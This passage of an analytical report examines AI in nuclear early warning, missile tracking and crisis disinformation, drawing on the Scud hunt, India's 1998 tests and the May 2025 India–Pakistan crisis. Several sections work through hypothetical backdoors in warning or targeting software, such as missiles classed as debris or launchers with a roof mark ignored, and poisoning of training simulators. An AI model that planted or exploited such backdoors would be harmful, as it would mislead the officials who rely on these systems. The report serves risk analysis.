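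Chinese forces have practised interfering with American warning satellites, according to The Washington Times (2024), and China has deployed weapons that can temporarily dazzle satellites. Dazzling would hide the number and direction of missiles better than it would hide an intention to attack, because in a crisis the satellite's operators might take it as the start of an attack.

The rule for combining sensor reports matters as much as the physics. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance (an invented figure) of deceiving each sensor, independently of the others, whether the aim is to make it report a false launch or miss a real one.

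| Sensors that must report a launch | Chance that a fake launch is accepted | Chance that a real launch is missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 47% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 47% |
| 8 of 15 | 5% | 5% |

A stricter rule for accepting a detection as real makes a missile-warning system harder to fool with fake signals, but it also makes real missiles easier to hide. Adding sensors is the only way to reduce both risks at once.

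An intruder inside the shared software would have better odds, because changing one output could fake or hide a launch. Hiding launches would probably be easier to keep up, because the software has to discard a huge number of harmless events and people seldom look at what it has discarded. A backdoor might make it classify missiles on a certain flight path as debris. By contrast, a false mass attack would get officers' attention immediately, and anyone with a direct sensor feed could contradict it.

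A system that predicts launches would be easier to deceive than one that detects them, because an opponent could fake the signs of a coming launch by moving trucks, sending radio messages or planting reports, without having to imitate a missile in flight.

### Training for an attack that has never happened

Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and conventional missile attacks, including Iraq's in 1991, and a model can learn from these recordings what a launch looks like. But no country has ever launched a large nuclear attack, so there are no recordings that show how many missiles would fly, in what order and with which decoys, or how the attacker would interfere with the satellites at the same time.

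Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's public warning system as a model for Golden Dome. A radar detection there can set off an alert within seconds without a human decision, because officials wrote the rules in advance and tested them against thousands of real launches. Nuclear warning has no such record. An unnecessary siren in Israel also only sends people to shelters for a few minutes, which is a small disruption compared with the benefit of a timely alert.

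Shaw and colleagues write that AI for nuclear warning would need synthetic data, meaning artificial examples of events that have not happened, because real examples are missing. One expert they interviewed urged great care in creating and checking this data. DIU treats the ability to generate or use such data as an advantage in a bid.

A simulated attack reflects what its designers believe about the enemy's plans. If the same simulator produces both the training data and the test data, a model can score well even when those beliefs are wrong. The simulator would also be an attractive target for data poisoning, since one hidden change could affect thousands of training examples and the tests meant to catch the error. Shaw and colleagues suggest keeping cryptographic records of which data trained a model. These would expose later tampering, but they couldn't show whether the simulation resembled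 a real attack.

Testing can prove little about how reliably a warning system would detect real attacks, because there are none to test it on. Under a hypothetical standard, a government might want to be 95% confident that its system would detect at least 99% of attacks. It would need to see the system detect about 300 independent attacks without missing one, since a system that detects 99% of attacks has about a 5% chance of detecting 300 in a row.

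False alarms are easier to test for because every day without an attack provides data, but this testing is also slow. To be 95% confident that false alarms happen less than once a century, the government would need about 300 years without one. The low-orbit satellites last about five years. Five years without a false alarm would rule out, with the same confidence, only rates worse than about one every 20 months. Engineers can get some evidence by replaying old recordings through new software, but recordings from older satellites can't show how new sensors would behave, and few if any include a deliberate deception.

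### Would AI make warning safer?

The experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed often said that more sensors and better ways of combining their data should reduce false warnings, reveal more about what an opponent is doing, and allow more chances to calm a crisis. The history of false alarms partly supports them. In 1979, officers spent several minutes establishing that the satellites and radars had detected none of the missiles on their screens. Software could check the screens against the sensor data in seconds, and would do so every time.

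AI could also give leaders more time. On Blair's timeline, crews take about three minutes to assess the first satellite detection. If software did most of that work in seconds, the president might have nearly ten minutes to deliberate instead of seven. Low-orbit satellites could track the missiles after their engines burn out and before radar first detects them, so the president would have better evidence before choosing. Missile defence might also help, because a leader facing a handful of apparent missiles could try to shoot them down instead of having to choose between retaliating and waiting.

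Shaw and colleagues also propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on whether an attack was real, so an error in one model would not be enough to cause a false warning. This sensibly extends the two-sensor rule and would probably work well against random faults.

It would work less well against errors that the models share. Models from different companies could make the same mistake if they all learned from one government simulator, and there are few alternatives to simulation. Similarly, the low-orbit satellites add new viewpoints but detect infrared, like the satellites in higher orbits, so they can't replace radar as a check based on different physics.

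Shared software also limits the benefit of adding sensors. In the invented example with 15 sensors, a fake launch succeeded 5% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance that the attacker controls the program that combines the reports, the figure rises to about 15%, and adding more sensors could not bring it below 10%.

The time that AI saves may not go to the president either, because Golden Dome needs it for interception. A crew that receives an answer in five seconds with a high confidence score may also feel less need to spend three minutes checking it, which would be a form of automation bias. Shaw and colleagues cite the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who expects AI to make it easier to insert false data into an opponent's systems than to detect that data. If Geist is right, a design that performs well against accidents could still become more vulnerable to deception.

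On the available evidence, AI will probably reduce accidental false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980. The case that it would also protect against deliberate deception is much weaker and depends on how engineers build the system. The most important design question is whether crews will still see infrared and radar reports that have not passed through the same software. Other questions are whether the models and their tests depend on one simulator, how many sensors must agree, what the software does when a sensor stops reporting, and whether Golden Dome's software will supply the nuclear warning crews or stay separate from them.

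Little of this is public. The United States has published the number and orbits of many satellites, some delays and costs, and DIU's speed limits and demand for provenance. It has not published the voting rules, error rates, training data or test results for its warning software. Some of that secrecy is justified, because an attacker who knew that eight of 15 sensors had to agree would know how many to deceive. Gopalaswamy and Dant's search of the contracts suggests that some of the other missing information may not exist yet. China and Russia publish far less, so outsiders can't tell whether a Chinese commander who received a satellite alarm would see the radar data separately or only a merged assessment.

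## Tracking and hiding mobile missiles and submarines

False data about where a country keeps its missiles may make a crisis less dangerous, although false data in a warning system usually does the opposite. A leader who expects to have enough weapons left to retaliate after an attack can doubt an alarm and wait. Decoys and camouflage therefore help preserve deterrence if they help those weapons survive.

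Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology is undermining the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening and hiding. The Belfer Center's summary of their article, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, reports that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. A second strike therefore depends more on weapons that an attacker can't find, namely missiles on trucks that scatter along roads and on submarines at sea. Lieber and Press accept that finding these is still very difficult but think it is getting easier.

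### Finding a launcher and keeping track of it

Satellite cameras are poorly suited to tracking mobile missiles and submarines. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave land visible from orbit for only about 30% of hours. They checked a year of weather at four US submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all four at once less than 1% of the time.

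Radar works at night and through cloud. It can build a detailed picture of the ground, or pick out moving vehicles by a slight change in the frequency of their echoes. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 large radar satellites for tracking missile launchers. The system would have cost $66–95 billion to build and run for 20 years, and could have imaged a given area in detail at most 40% of the time.

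Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds small ones for $5–10 million each, although each covers only about a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the 2007 study. On those figures, about 2,100 small satellites would match the coverage of the original 21 and cost $10–21 billion to build, compared with $33–46 billion. They might be worse at detecting slow trucks, but the price no longer rules out such a system. Other satellites can locate a launcher if its crew transmits radio signals.

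No team of analysts could examine all these images and signals in time, so tracking depends on software. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* describes a design that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published in spring 2026 in the journal of a Chinese military university. A language model splits a request into smaller tasks, assigns them to specialised programs and draws conclusions from the results. The system can combine satellite images with information from drones, cameras and people on the ground. In a port-monitoring test, it cut analysis time from 342 seconds to 198 and, according to the study, raised the share of tasks completed successfully from 70% to 90%.

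That is weak evidence about missile launchers, because ships in port are large and nobody was trying to hide them. The system also switched automatically to another image-recognition model when the first one failed. This makes the system more reliable, but an analyst who sees only the final conclusion may not know which model examined the picture or what can fool that model.

Private companies also sell this kind of analysis. During the war with Iran, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reported that MizarVision had used AI to count aircraft at American bases and follow two aircraft carrier groups. Jing'an Technology said it had tracked more than 100 US warships. It also posted what it claimed was a recording of two stealth bombers talking to each other, then deleted it. US officials doubted that Chinese companies could listen in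 on stealth bombers, and analysts pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president had surprised Beijing. A carrier is far easier to follow than a missile truck hidden under trees. Some of the data probably comes from the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast, which crews can switch off or fake.

Submarines are harder to find from space. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises surface waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A submarine at 5 knots, 100 metres down, produces no detectable waves. Navies have had more success with underwater microphones. During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, according to the Belfer Center. Machine learning may help separate the faint sound of a submarine's engine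 from the noise of whales and merchant ships. But modern submarines are quieter, and an underwater drone playing recorded submarine noise could mislead searchers, as recordings of trucks did in Laos.

Even a launcher that the attacker has found may escape, because a long-range missile takes 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. The attacker could bombard everywhere the launcher might have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads for each launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive across country. The attacker would need fewer warheads if it could send the missile the launcher's updated position in flight, but a rival might falsify the update and divert the warhead. Concern about such interference has kept the United States from equipping its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch.

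### The hunt for Iraq's Scud launchers

The best-known wartime search for mobile missiles, the hunt for Iraqi Scuds during the 1991 Gulf War, went badly. Iraq fired 88 Scuds at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain in January and February. The missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, but the United States feared that they would draw Israel into the war and split the American coalition with Arab states.

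*Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets* (Rosenau, 2001), a RAND study, describes how Iraqi missile crews avoided attack. They hid launchers in gullies and under road bridges, disguised supply vehicles as civilian buses, and put out realistic decoys, some from East Germany. The fixed launch sites that the coalition bombed on the first night were also decoys. The crews also cut the time to set up and fire a missile from about 90 minutes to less than 30.

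Coalition pilots sighted mobile launchers 42 times but could aim well enough to release weapons only eight times. A launcher looked almost the same as an ordinary truck on their sensors. Estimates of the damage fell sharply after the war. Time reported the wartime American figure alongside Iraq's denial, and the Department of Defense later published a much more sceptical assessment.

| Source | Mobile launchers destroyed |
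|---|---|
| Aircrews' reports | About 100 struck |
| American commanders during the war | 16 |
| US special forces officers, for their own teams | As many as 12 |
| US Air Force survey after the war | "No indisputable proof" that aircraft had destroyed any |
| Iraq | None |

The survey found that most, and possibly all, of the 100 targets were decoys, other vehicles or objects that looked like launchers. UN inspectors found up to 19 mobile launchers in Iraq after the war, although some of these may have been only parts.

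The hunt may have slowed the Iraqi crews. They fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day after that, but the rate rose again near the end. In a nuclear war, slowing the rate of fire would help little if each missile could destroy a city.

Sensors have improved greatly since 1991, and a nuclear-armed state can study a rival's launchers for years in peacetime. But each Scud launch produced a fireball that coalition soldiers could see from 30 miles away. A nuclear attacker would lack that advantage, because a disarming strike has to find the launchers before they fire.

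### How India hid its nuclear test preparations

India's concealment of its 1998 nuclear tests involved a fixed site, but it shows how much a state gains from knowing what a rival's analysts look for. In 1995, US satellites photographed preparations for a test at Pokhran, in Rajasthan. The American ambassador showed Indian officials some of the pictures and demanded that India stop. According to *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021), India suspended the test but had learned which signs gave the work away.

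Three years later, engineers at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy machines to their usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore military uniforms at the site. At a missile range more than a thousand miles away, India prepared to test a small air-defence missile but brought in extra equipment to make it look like a test of an intermediate-range ballistic missile. This reportedly drew the satellites away from Pokhran. On 11 May India carried out three nuclear explosions, which took the US government by surprise.

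Clark gives much of the credit to the deception, but American failures also helped. Diamond (1998), in *India able to evade satellites*, reported that the first clear signs appeared in imagery the night before, when none of the analysts responsible for India were on alert. The National Security Archive writes that satellite pictures could have given early warning if someone had analysed them in time. Best (1998), in *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests*, quotes the admiral who led the official review as saying there was "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". India's ruling party had also promised nuclear weapons in its election manifesto, but analysts tended to discount actions they thought irrational.

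Software that examined every picture as it arrived might have raised the alarm that night, so the case partly supports those who expect AI to help find mobile missiles and submarines. The software would have been less useful in the preceding weeks, because India had removed the signs that American analysts looked for, and a model trained on those analysts' labels would probably have relied on the same signs.

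### Launchers, decoys and warheads

A simple calculation shows when decoys protect a missile force. Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers (all the numbers here are invented). An attacker finds 95% of them and aims one warhead at each, which destroys a launcher 90% of the time. The number that survive is

100 − (real launchers attacked × 0.9)

Without decoys, the attacker strikes 95 launchers and about 14 survive. If the defender adds 300 convincing decoys, which the attacker finds at the same rate as real launchers, the attacker sees 380 apparent launchers, a quarter of them real. With 200 warheads, it hits about 50 real launchers and destroys 45, so about 55 survive.

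| Decoys | Attacker's warheads | Real launchers attacked | Real launchers surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 95 | 14 |
| 300, all convincing | 200 | 50 | 55 |
| 300, all convincing | 380 | 95 | 14 |
| 300, attacker recognises two-thirds | 200 | 95 | 14 |

The decoys work by using up warheads, which also keeps the attacker from striking twice. Without decoys, the attacker would have 105 warheads left after the first round and could aim a second one at each launcher, leaving only about six launchers intact. The decoys give no protection if the attacker has enough warheads to hit every launcher and decoy, or if its software can reject enough decoys to bring the number of targets below 200.

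If launchers could move before the warheads arrived, and the attacker needed five warheads for each apparent launcher, 200 warheads would cover only 40 apparent launchers. About 64 real launchers would then survive without decoys, and 91 with them. A good road network can therefore protect launchers even if the decoys are poor.

These figures are averages, which can hide very different outcomes. Suppose there are no decoys and the attacker's model normally finds every launcher, but there is a 5% chance that it contains a backdoor that makes it ignore any launcher with a certain mark on its roof. The defender has painted that mark on all 100 launchers. The model still finds 95% of launchers on average, and the average number of survivors is still 14.5. But there is a 95% chance that the model finds every launcher and about 10 survive, and a 5% chance that it finds none and all 100 survive.

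Looking again would correct most random misses, but a backdoored model would miss the same marked launchers on every pass.

An attacker that found no launchers would realise that something was wrong, so a more careful defender could mark 60 of its 100 launchers and set out 60 unmarked decoys. The backdoored model would then report the expected 100 launchers, but only 40 would be real. The attack would destroy about 36 real launchers and leave 64.

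### Geist's case that deception will keep up

Edward Geist of RAND argues that AI will help states hide their weapons at least as much as it helps rivals find them. Geist and Blumenthal wrote in *Military Deception* (2019) that "technologies of misdirection are winning". Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, which Lin reviews in detail in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2025).

Lin finds two separate arguments in the book for why more data won't reveal everything. One is that some of the data will be false. An analyst or a program therefore needs a theory of which reports to ignore, but can't derive that theory from the data because the reports that would support it may also be false. If the theory is wrong, collecting more data may only make the wrong answer look better supported.

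The other argument comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. Each new sensor rules out some explanations of what is happening, but it also gives the computer more data to match with data from the other sensors. If 20 similar trucks drive into a forest and 20 drive out an hour later, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match them. A computer can still find the most likely match quickly, because there is a fast method for linking two sets of sightings. For three or more sets, nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer.

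This limit matters less than it first appears. Lin notes that it applies to the worst possible cases and that real battlefields may be easier. Programs can also look for a nearly optimal answer, as tracking software usually does. An attacker needs only a picture good enough to locate most of the launchers. The argument from false data is stronger because a faster computer can't correct the data.

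Geist also expects the hider to respond. A state knows its own launchers better than its rival does, and it can test camouflage and decoys before using them. Lin compares such responses to bombers flying low and dropping radar-reflecting chaff once radar could detect them. In 1996 the head of the US Air Force predicted that it would become possible in the first quarter of the 21st century to find and target anything that moved on the earth's surface. That period has ended, and nothing public suggests that any country can do this.

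Fetter and Sankaran describe countermeasures that fit Geist's argument. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile whose launcher looked like an ordinary lorry. Even in the sharpest satellite images, it would have been indistinguishable from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads. Generative AI could also produce realistic radio traffic for hundreds of cheap decoy transmitters. States may keep their most effective deceptions out of peacetime exercises, so a rival would have no examples of them to train its model on until a war began.

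Geist calls such combinations of decoys, forged signals and patterns that fool image models "fog-of-war machines", according to Insight Turkey's review, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. He expects states to protect themselves by undermining their rivals' understanding of events. If he is right, no leader could be confident of destroying all an enemy's missiles, and nuclear deterrence would hold.

### Whether a fooled rival would hold back

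Deception can protect missiles without preventing an attack on them. In the backdoor example, the attacker sees 100 launchers, expects to destroy 90 of them, and has no reason to suspect that 64 will survive. The Scud hunt shows how easily such overconfidence can arise. Aircrews reported striking about 100 mobile launchers when American intelligence thought Iraq had about 36, and commanders still announced 16 kills.

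Geist partly answers this, because he wants rivals to be uncertain rather than confidently wrong. According to Insight Turkey, he proposes creating situations with several plausible explanations, none of which the rival can quickly confirm. Decoys suit this purpose well because a government can advertise them, unlike a backdoor. If it announces that it has 300 decoys without revealing which launchers are real, the attacker will know that its target list is unreliable.

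The leader also has to hear about the uncertainty. Software that combines thousands of doubtful sightings into one figure, such as "95% located", may hide it. A general who wants to attack may not ask how the software reached that figure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that the risks states take with AI in nuclear matters depend on their beliefs about technological progress as well as on the progress itself. A leader who believes AI can reliably find mobile missiles could be dangerous even if that belief is false.

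Geist is probably right that a disarming strike on a large mobile force would remain unreliable. His conclusion that deterrence will therefore hold is less certain, because it assumes leaders will recognise how unreliable such a strike would be.

### A defender that doubts its own decoys

The defender can't be sure its deception is working either. It can test decoys against its own satellites and public image models, but not against the rival's secret software. Decoys from the same factory may also share a flaw, such as cooling too quickly after sunset, that would let the rival reject all 300 at once. In that case, survivors in the example with 200 warheads would fall from about 55 to about 14. A cautious government that thought both results possible would plan for 14 survivors.

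One response is to build more missiles. The state would need about 235 real launchers, without relying on decoys, to be sure that 55 would survive an attack by 200 warheads. Fetter and Sankaran think a capable state should be able to counter constant surveillance with camouflage and deception, but they doubt governments will consider these measures enough without adding weapons. The rival would then see the arsenal growing and might add warheads of its own.

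In a crisis, a worried government might instead send its launchers out of their bases early. That would make them harder to hit, but satellites could detect the preparations. Fetter and Sankaran warn that a rival who already expected war might attack before the launchers scattered. Keeping some launchers away from their bases all the time would avoid a sudden dispersal, but it costs more and makes accidents more likely. The government might also plan to launch on warning, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital.

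Doubt about whether their nuclear forces would survive an attack could also lead states to automate more. Horowitz finds that states more confident in their second-strike capability seem less likely to use AI in ways that could speed up escalation. If so, AI surveillance that never located a launcher could still lead a rival to change its forces in dangerous ways.

### Rich states and poor ones

Deception may mainly benefit states that can already afford good sensors. The Belfer Center expects the gap between strong and weak nuclear powers to widen, with the strongest able to protect their own weapons while threatening everyone else's. A rich country can launch hundreds of radar satellites, test its decoys against them, and buy enough warheads to attack every apparent launcher. It can also build quiet submarines, which few countries can do. A state with a dozen launchers and a small road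 network has fewer places to hide them.

Many countermeasures to tracking are cheap. Iraq was much poorer than the countries hunting its Scuds, but it protected them by hiding them under bridges, deploying realistic decoys and using crews that worked quickly. It also had about 29,000 square miles of western desert to hide them in, an advantage that North Korea, for example, lacks. Decoy transmitters and small radar satellites both cost little, so weaker states may become better at both hiding and searching.

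How this works out will depend on the pair of rivals. Insight Turkey criticises Geist's book for saying little about South Asia and the Middle East, where arsenals are smaller and distances shorter. If a missile can reach a launcher in a few minutes, the launcher can't drive far before impact. The defender then depends more on its decoys and has less time to find out whether they have worked.

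## Fabricated reports in the India–Pakistan crisis of 2025

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and false reports about the fighting spread on television and social media. The best-known report claimed that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store. Intelligence analysts follow these channels too, so such stories can end up in their assessments.

The dates of the fighting come from the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) and from McClafferty (2026) in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* draws on 30 interviews with experts, former diplomats and former officers from both countries. Times are in Pakistani local time.

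| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 April | Gunmen kill 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir; India blames Pakistan, which denies involvement |
| 7 May | India strikes nine sites that it links to terrorist groups |
| 7–9 May | The two sides attack each other with drones |
| 9 May, 9 p.m. | The US vice-president, J.D. Vance, warns India's prime minister of a "dramatic escalation" |
| 10 May, 2–2.30 a.m. | India strikes Nur Khan airbase, one of about eleven military sites it attacks that night |
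| 10 May, 7.30 a.m. | Reports say that Pakistan's prime minister has called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons; the defence minister denies it a few hours later |
| 10 May, 3 p.m. | Senior officers from the two armies agree a ceasefire by telephone |
| 11 May | The rumour about the nuclear store spreads |

The most dangerous news of the crisis, India's strike on Nur Khan, was probably true. Nur Khan is close to Islamabad and just over a mile from the military staff who plan Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons. Former Indian officers told McClafferty that the strike was not aimed at nuclear facilities, but Pakistan could still have taken it as a sign that India could destroy its nuclear command. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said in a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld that the attack "left us with no option but to retaliate".

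### The rumour about Kirana Hills

The false claims drew on real strikes. On the same night, India cratered a runway at Sargodha airbase, near the Kirana Hills, where many people believe Pakistan stores nuclear warheads. According to The Sunday Guardian's *Kirana Hills*, a story that India had struck the hills began circulating on the afternoon of 11 May, and news channels and WhatsApp groups amplified it.

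People who shared the story cited a memo alleging a radiation leak, photographs said to show American officials near the hills after the strike, and videos. BOOM's *Old Kazak Nuke Test Site Photos Falsely Shared As Pakistan's Kirana Hills* (2025) traced the photographs to a closed Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The Stimson Center found that at least one of the videos came from a different conflict.

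India's director general of air operations, A.K. Bharti, denied the story on 12 May. The Quint's *Did India Strike Pakistan’s Nuclear Sites?* quotes him as saying that the air force did not know what was in the hills and had not targeted it. The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan IAEA* (2025) reports that by 15 May the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors, had stated that, based on the information available to it, there had been no radiation leak or release from any Pakistani nuclear facility. The IAEA's statement did not address whether a missile had hit the hills.

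In July the independent imagery analyst Damien Symon published a satellite picture from June and marked what Symon identified as the place where an Indian strike had hit Kirana Hills. Business Today (2025) suggested it might have been a warning shot. A warning shot would make Bharti's denial false, but a stray missile aimed at the airbase would fit both the picture and the denial. The leak almost certainly did not happen, but a strike on the hillside remains possible.

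### Did a false report change a decision?

In June 2025, Matt Korda of SIPRI said that strikes on nuclear-related military sites, combined with "third-party disinformation", had "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the SIPRI press release that quotes him, does not define "third-party disinformation" or give an example. The phrase most naturally means false information from outside the two governments, and the source could be a foreign state, a television channel or someone with a phone. Korda was describing a risk and did not claim that a false report had changed either government's actions.

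No public evidence shows that a fabricated report affected the fighting. The story about Kirana Hills is very unlikely to have done so because it spread mainly after the ceasefire, though some posts may have appeared before it, since The Quint mentions posts over "the past few days". McClafferty says disinformation could accelerate unintended escalation, but concludes that such escalation did not happen.

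The United States gave its warning on 9 May, only a day after Vance had said the war was none of America's business. New intelligence had changed the administration's mind. The Stimson Center suggested that month that Pakistan might have been preparing missiles or changing the readiness of its nuclear weapons. McClafferty cites a later press report that the intelligence concerned an Indian launch of a BrahMos cruise missile. Debris suggests that India had already used BrahMos missiles on 7 May, so another launch doesn't fully explain the alarm. Nothing published suggests that anyone had fabricated the intelligence.

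Fabrications took up officials' time. Wan (2026), in *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk*, cites a report that India's chief of defence staff put the effort spent countering fake news at 15%. Wan also argues that AI-made disinformation could easily have prolonged the conflict and possibly led to a nuclear confrontation. "Easily" seems too strong, because both governments had good information about their own losses, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) found that both took steps to avoid escalation.

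Some of the false information came from officials. Pakistan's military denied sending drones into India on the night of 7 May, despite strong evidence of an attack. Pakistanis who believed the denial saw India's retaliation the next morning as new aggression, and some members of the elite complained that their government should have hit back sooner. At about 1.45 a.m. on 10 May, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles that landed in India. The Stimson Center found no evidence for this and thinks Pakistan may have wanted a pretext for its own missile attack, or may have misread signs of the Indian strikes. If Pakistan did misread them, a warning error reached the public within minutes.

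### When software reads the news

Agencies can't ignore public material, because much of it is valuable. An agency that discarded it would have known less about the conflict than a careful outsider. The Stimson Center's account relies on photographs of debris posted on the social network X to identify weapons, and on commercial satellite pictures to check both sides' claims of damage.

But the volume of material pushes agencies to use software. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo had already combined public sources with secret intercepts, and false web pages can also corrupt the language models. Suppose that in a crisis the software collects 10,000 fabricated posts about nuclear sites in a day and 20 genuine ones (the numbers are invented), and a filter removes 99% of the fabrications and none of the genuine posts. Analysts would still receive 120 posts, 100 of them false.

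The Kirana Hills story illustrates the problem such a filter would face. The photographs from Kazakhstan were genuine and only the caption was false, so a program that looks for signs of AI generation would have passed them. Fact-checkers usually expose recycled material by finding an earlier copy. EBU Spotlight's *Fact-Check Dispatch* reports that BBC Verify did this with a clip that supposedly showed Pakistan destroying an Indian brigade headquarters. Software can search for earlier copies too, but only if its developers have included that step and its archive contains the original.

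Software that merges sources might also have rated the story as well supported, because a memo, photographs, videos and television reports appeared to back it, as did a later satellite picture that may show a real crater. The software could treat the crater as confirmation of the leak, though a missile can hit a hillside without releasing radiation.

Corrections were also slow compared with the fighting. India took about a day to deny the strike, and the IAEA took about four days to comment on the leak. Little more than ten hours passed between the attack on Nur Khan and the 12.45 p.m. call that opened the ceasefire talks. If the rumour had started on the night of the attack, the leaders would have had to judge it without either statement.

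### Fake strikes in the war with Iran

Similar fabrications appeared during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026) describes videos that appeared to show Iranian missiles hitting the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln. One post said the ship had sunk. US Central Command replied that Iran had fired missiles, but that they "didn't even come close". In another case, millions of people watched a TikTok video that appeared to show an Israeli F-35 fighter being shot down, but the footage came from a video game.

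The navy could disprove the first story because the carrier was still operating, and a ship that size is hard to hide. A false report about a secret nuclear store is much harder to disprove. Pakistan could have refuted a claim of serious damage most convincingly by letting outsiders inspect it, which no nuclear-armed state would want to do.

Professional training may not offer much protection against deepfakes. In a NATO experiment in late 2025, the company Reality Defender inserted deepfakes into realistic scenarios and found that experienced war planners were susceptible to them. The company sells deepfake detection, so it had an interest in that result. Officers might also dismiss genuine evidence of an attack as fake, as researchers at University College Cork found some people had done with real footage of the war in Ukraine.

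### How a third party might start a nuclear war

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small or new nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst that starts a reaction and is unchanged by it. It never happened, but Johnson (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that new technology has made it more plausible.

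Johnson opens with an example from 2016, when a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said the report was fiction. Asif was defence minister again in 2025, when he denied that the nuclear command was meeting. The 2016 case is better evidence than anything from May 2025 that a fabricated report can provoke a reaction from a senior official, though it led to a tweet and not an alert.

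In the older version of catalytic war, the third party would probably have needed a nuclear weapon of its own. Johnson thinks it could now use false information or a cyberattack on early-warning satellites and radars instead. Most non-state groups would still be unable to mount a serious attack on those systems, but AI should reduce the skill and money required. Johnson also expects the volume of data in a crisis to push leaders towards quick, intuitive judgements, which an attacker can exploit with a fabricated report.

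The argument needs a chain of events, and the 2025 crisis supports the early links much better than the later ones.

| Step | Evidence from May 2025 |
|---|---|
| A third party releases a false report | Many false reports, but little public evidence that another state or group was trying to provoke a war |
| The report reaches officials | Strong: India's military spent much effort on countering fabrications |
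| Officials believe it and blame their rival | No documented case involving nuclear forces |
| They alert or use their forces because of it | None |
| The rival responds, and the exchange becomes nuclear | None |

The number of steps between a false report and nuclear war is only partly reassuring. If each of the last four steps had a one-in-ten chance of happening (an invented figure), one false report in 10,000 would lead to nuclear war. In a severe crisis, however, fear and haste would make every step more likely at the same time. If each chance rose to one in three, one false report in 81 would lead to nuclear war.

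### What stands in the way

Governments can check a report privately before acting on it. Pakistan could have sent someone to look at Kirana Hills, and India knew where it had aimed its missiles, so the two governments were the hardest to fool about the reported strike. A false report about a rival's intentions would be more effective. If a forged recording suggested that Pakistan was moving warheads to its launchers, India would have to rely on its own sensors, which might show trucks on a road but not what they carried.

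The two armies also have a hotline, but on the morning of 10 May India's director general of military operations was reportedly in a meeting when his Pakistani counterpart called, and they did not speak for another four hours. Sood, a former Indian diplomat, writes in *Escalation Dynamics under the Nuclear Shadow* that the two countries tend not to use their established channels in a crisis and need outsiders to help them. A call also helps only if the listener believes it, and Pakistan might have struggled to convince India that an alarming report was false after denying drone attacks that India had watched on radar.

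The strongest objection is that leaders have good reasons to wait. McClafferty concludes that neither side saw much to gain from using nuclear weapons first, and the Stimson Center found less open nuclear signalling than in many earlier crises. A fabricated report would have had to overcome that caution, which might be weaker next time because both sides believe they controlled the escalation in 2025. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to start from where this one ended.

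A deceiver might also have more success targeting Washington. The Stimson Center notes that Pakistan seems to have moved nuclear forces in the past partly so that the United States would notice and intervene. India, Pakistan or a third country could try to prompt US intervention with fabricated evidence. American pressure might then calm the crisis, as it seems to have done in 2025, but it could also lead the other side to think that time was running out.

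The attack at Pahalgam, in which a few gunmen set off a conflict between two nuclear-armed states, was the closest event to catalytic war in 2025. Whether it counts depends on who was behind it. India says Pakistan sponsored the gunmen, which would mean there was no third party, while Pakistan calls the attack a false-flag operation. A militant group called the Resistance Front claimed responsibility and then withdrew the claim. India took 15 days to respond and published little of its evidence, but most foreign governments accepted its conclusion because Pakistan has a long record of supporting such groups. A third party that wanted to start a war could exploit the fact that governments readily blame Pakistan, and a real attack would probably work better than a fake video.

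## Pledges of human control and reviews of nuclear systems

Governments have mostly responded to the risks of AI in nuclear forces by promising that people will stay in control. How well these promises protect against false data depends on what people are supposed to control.

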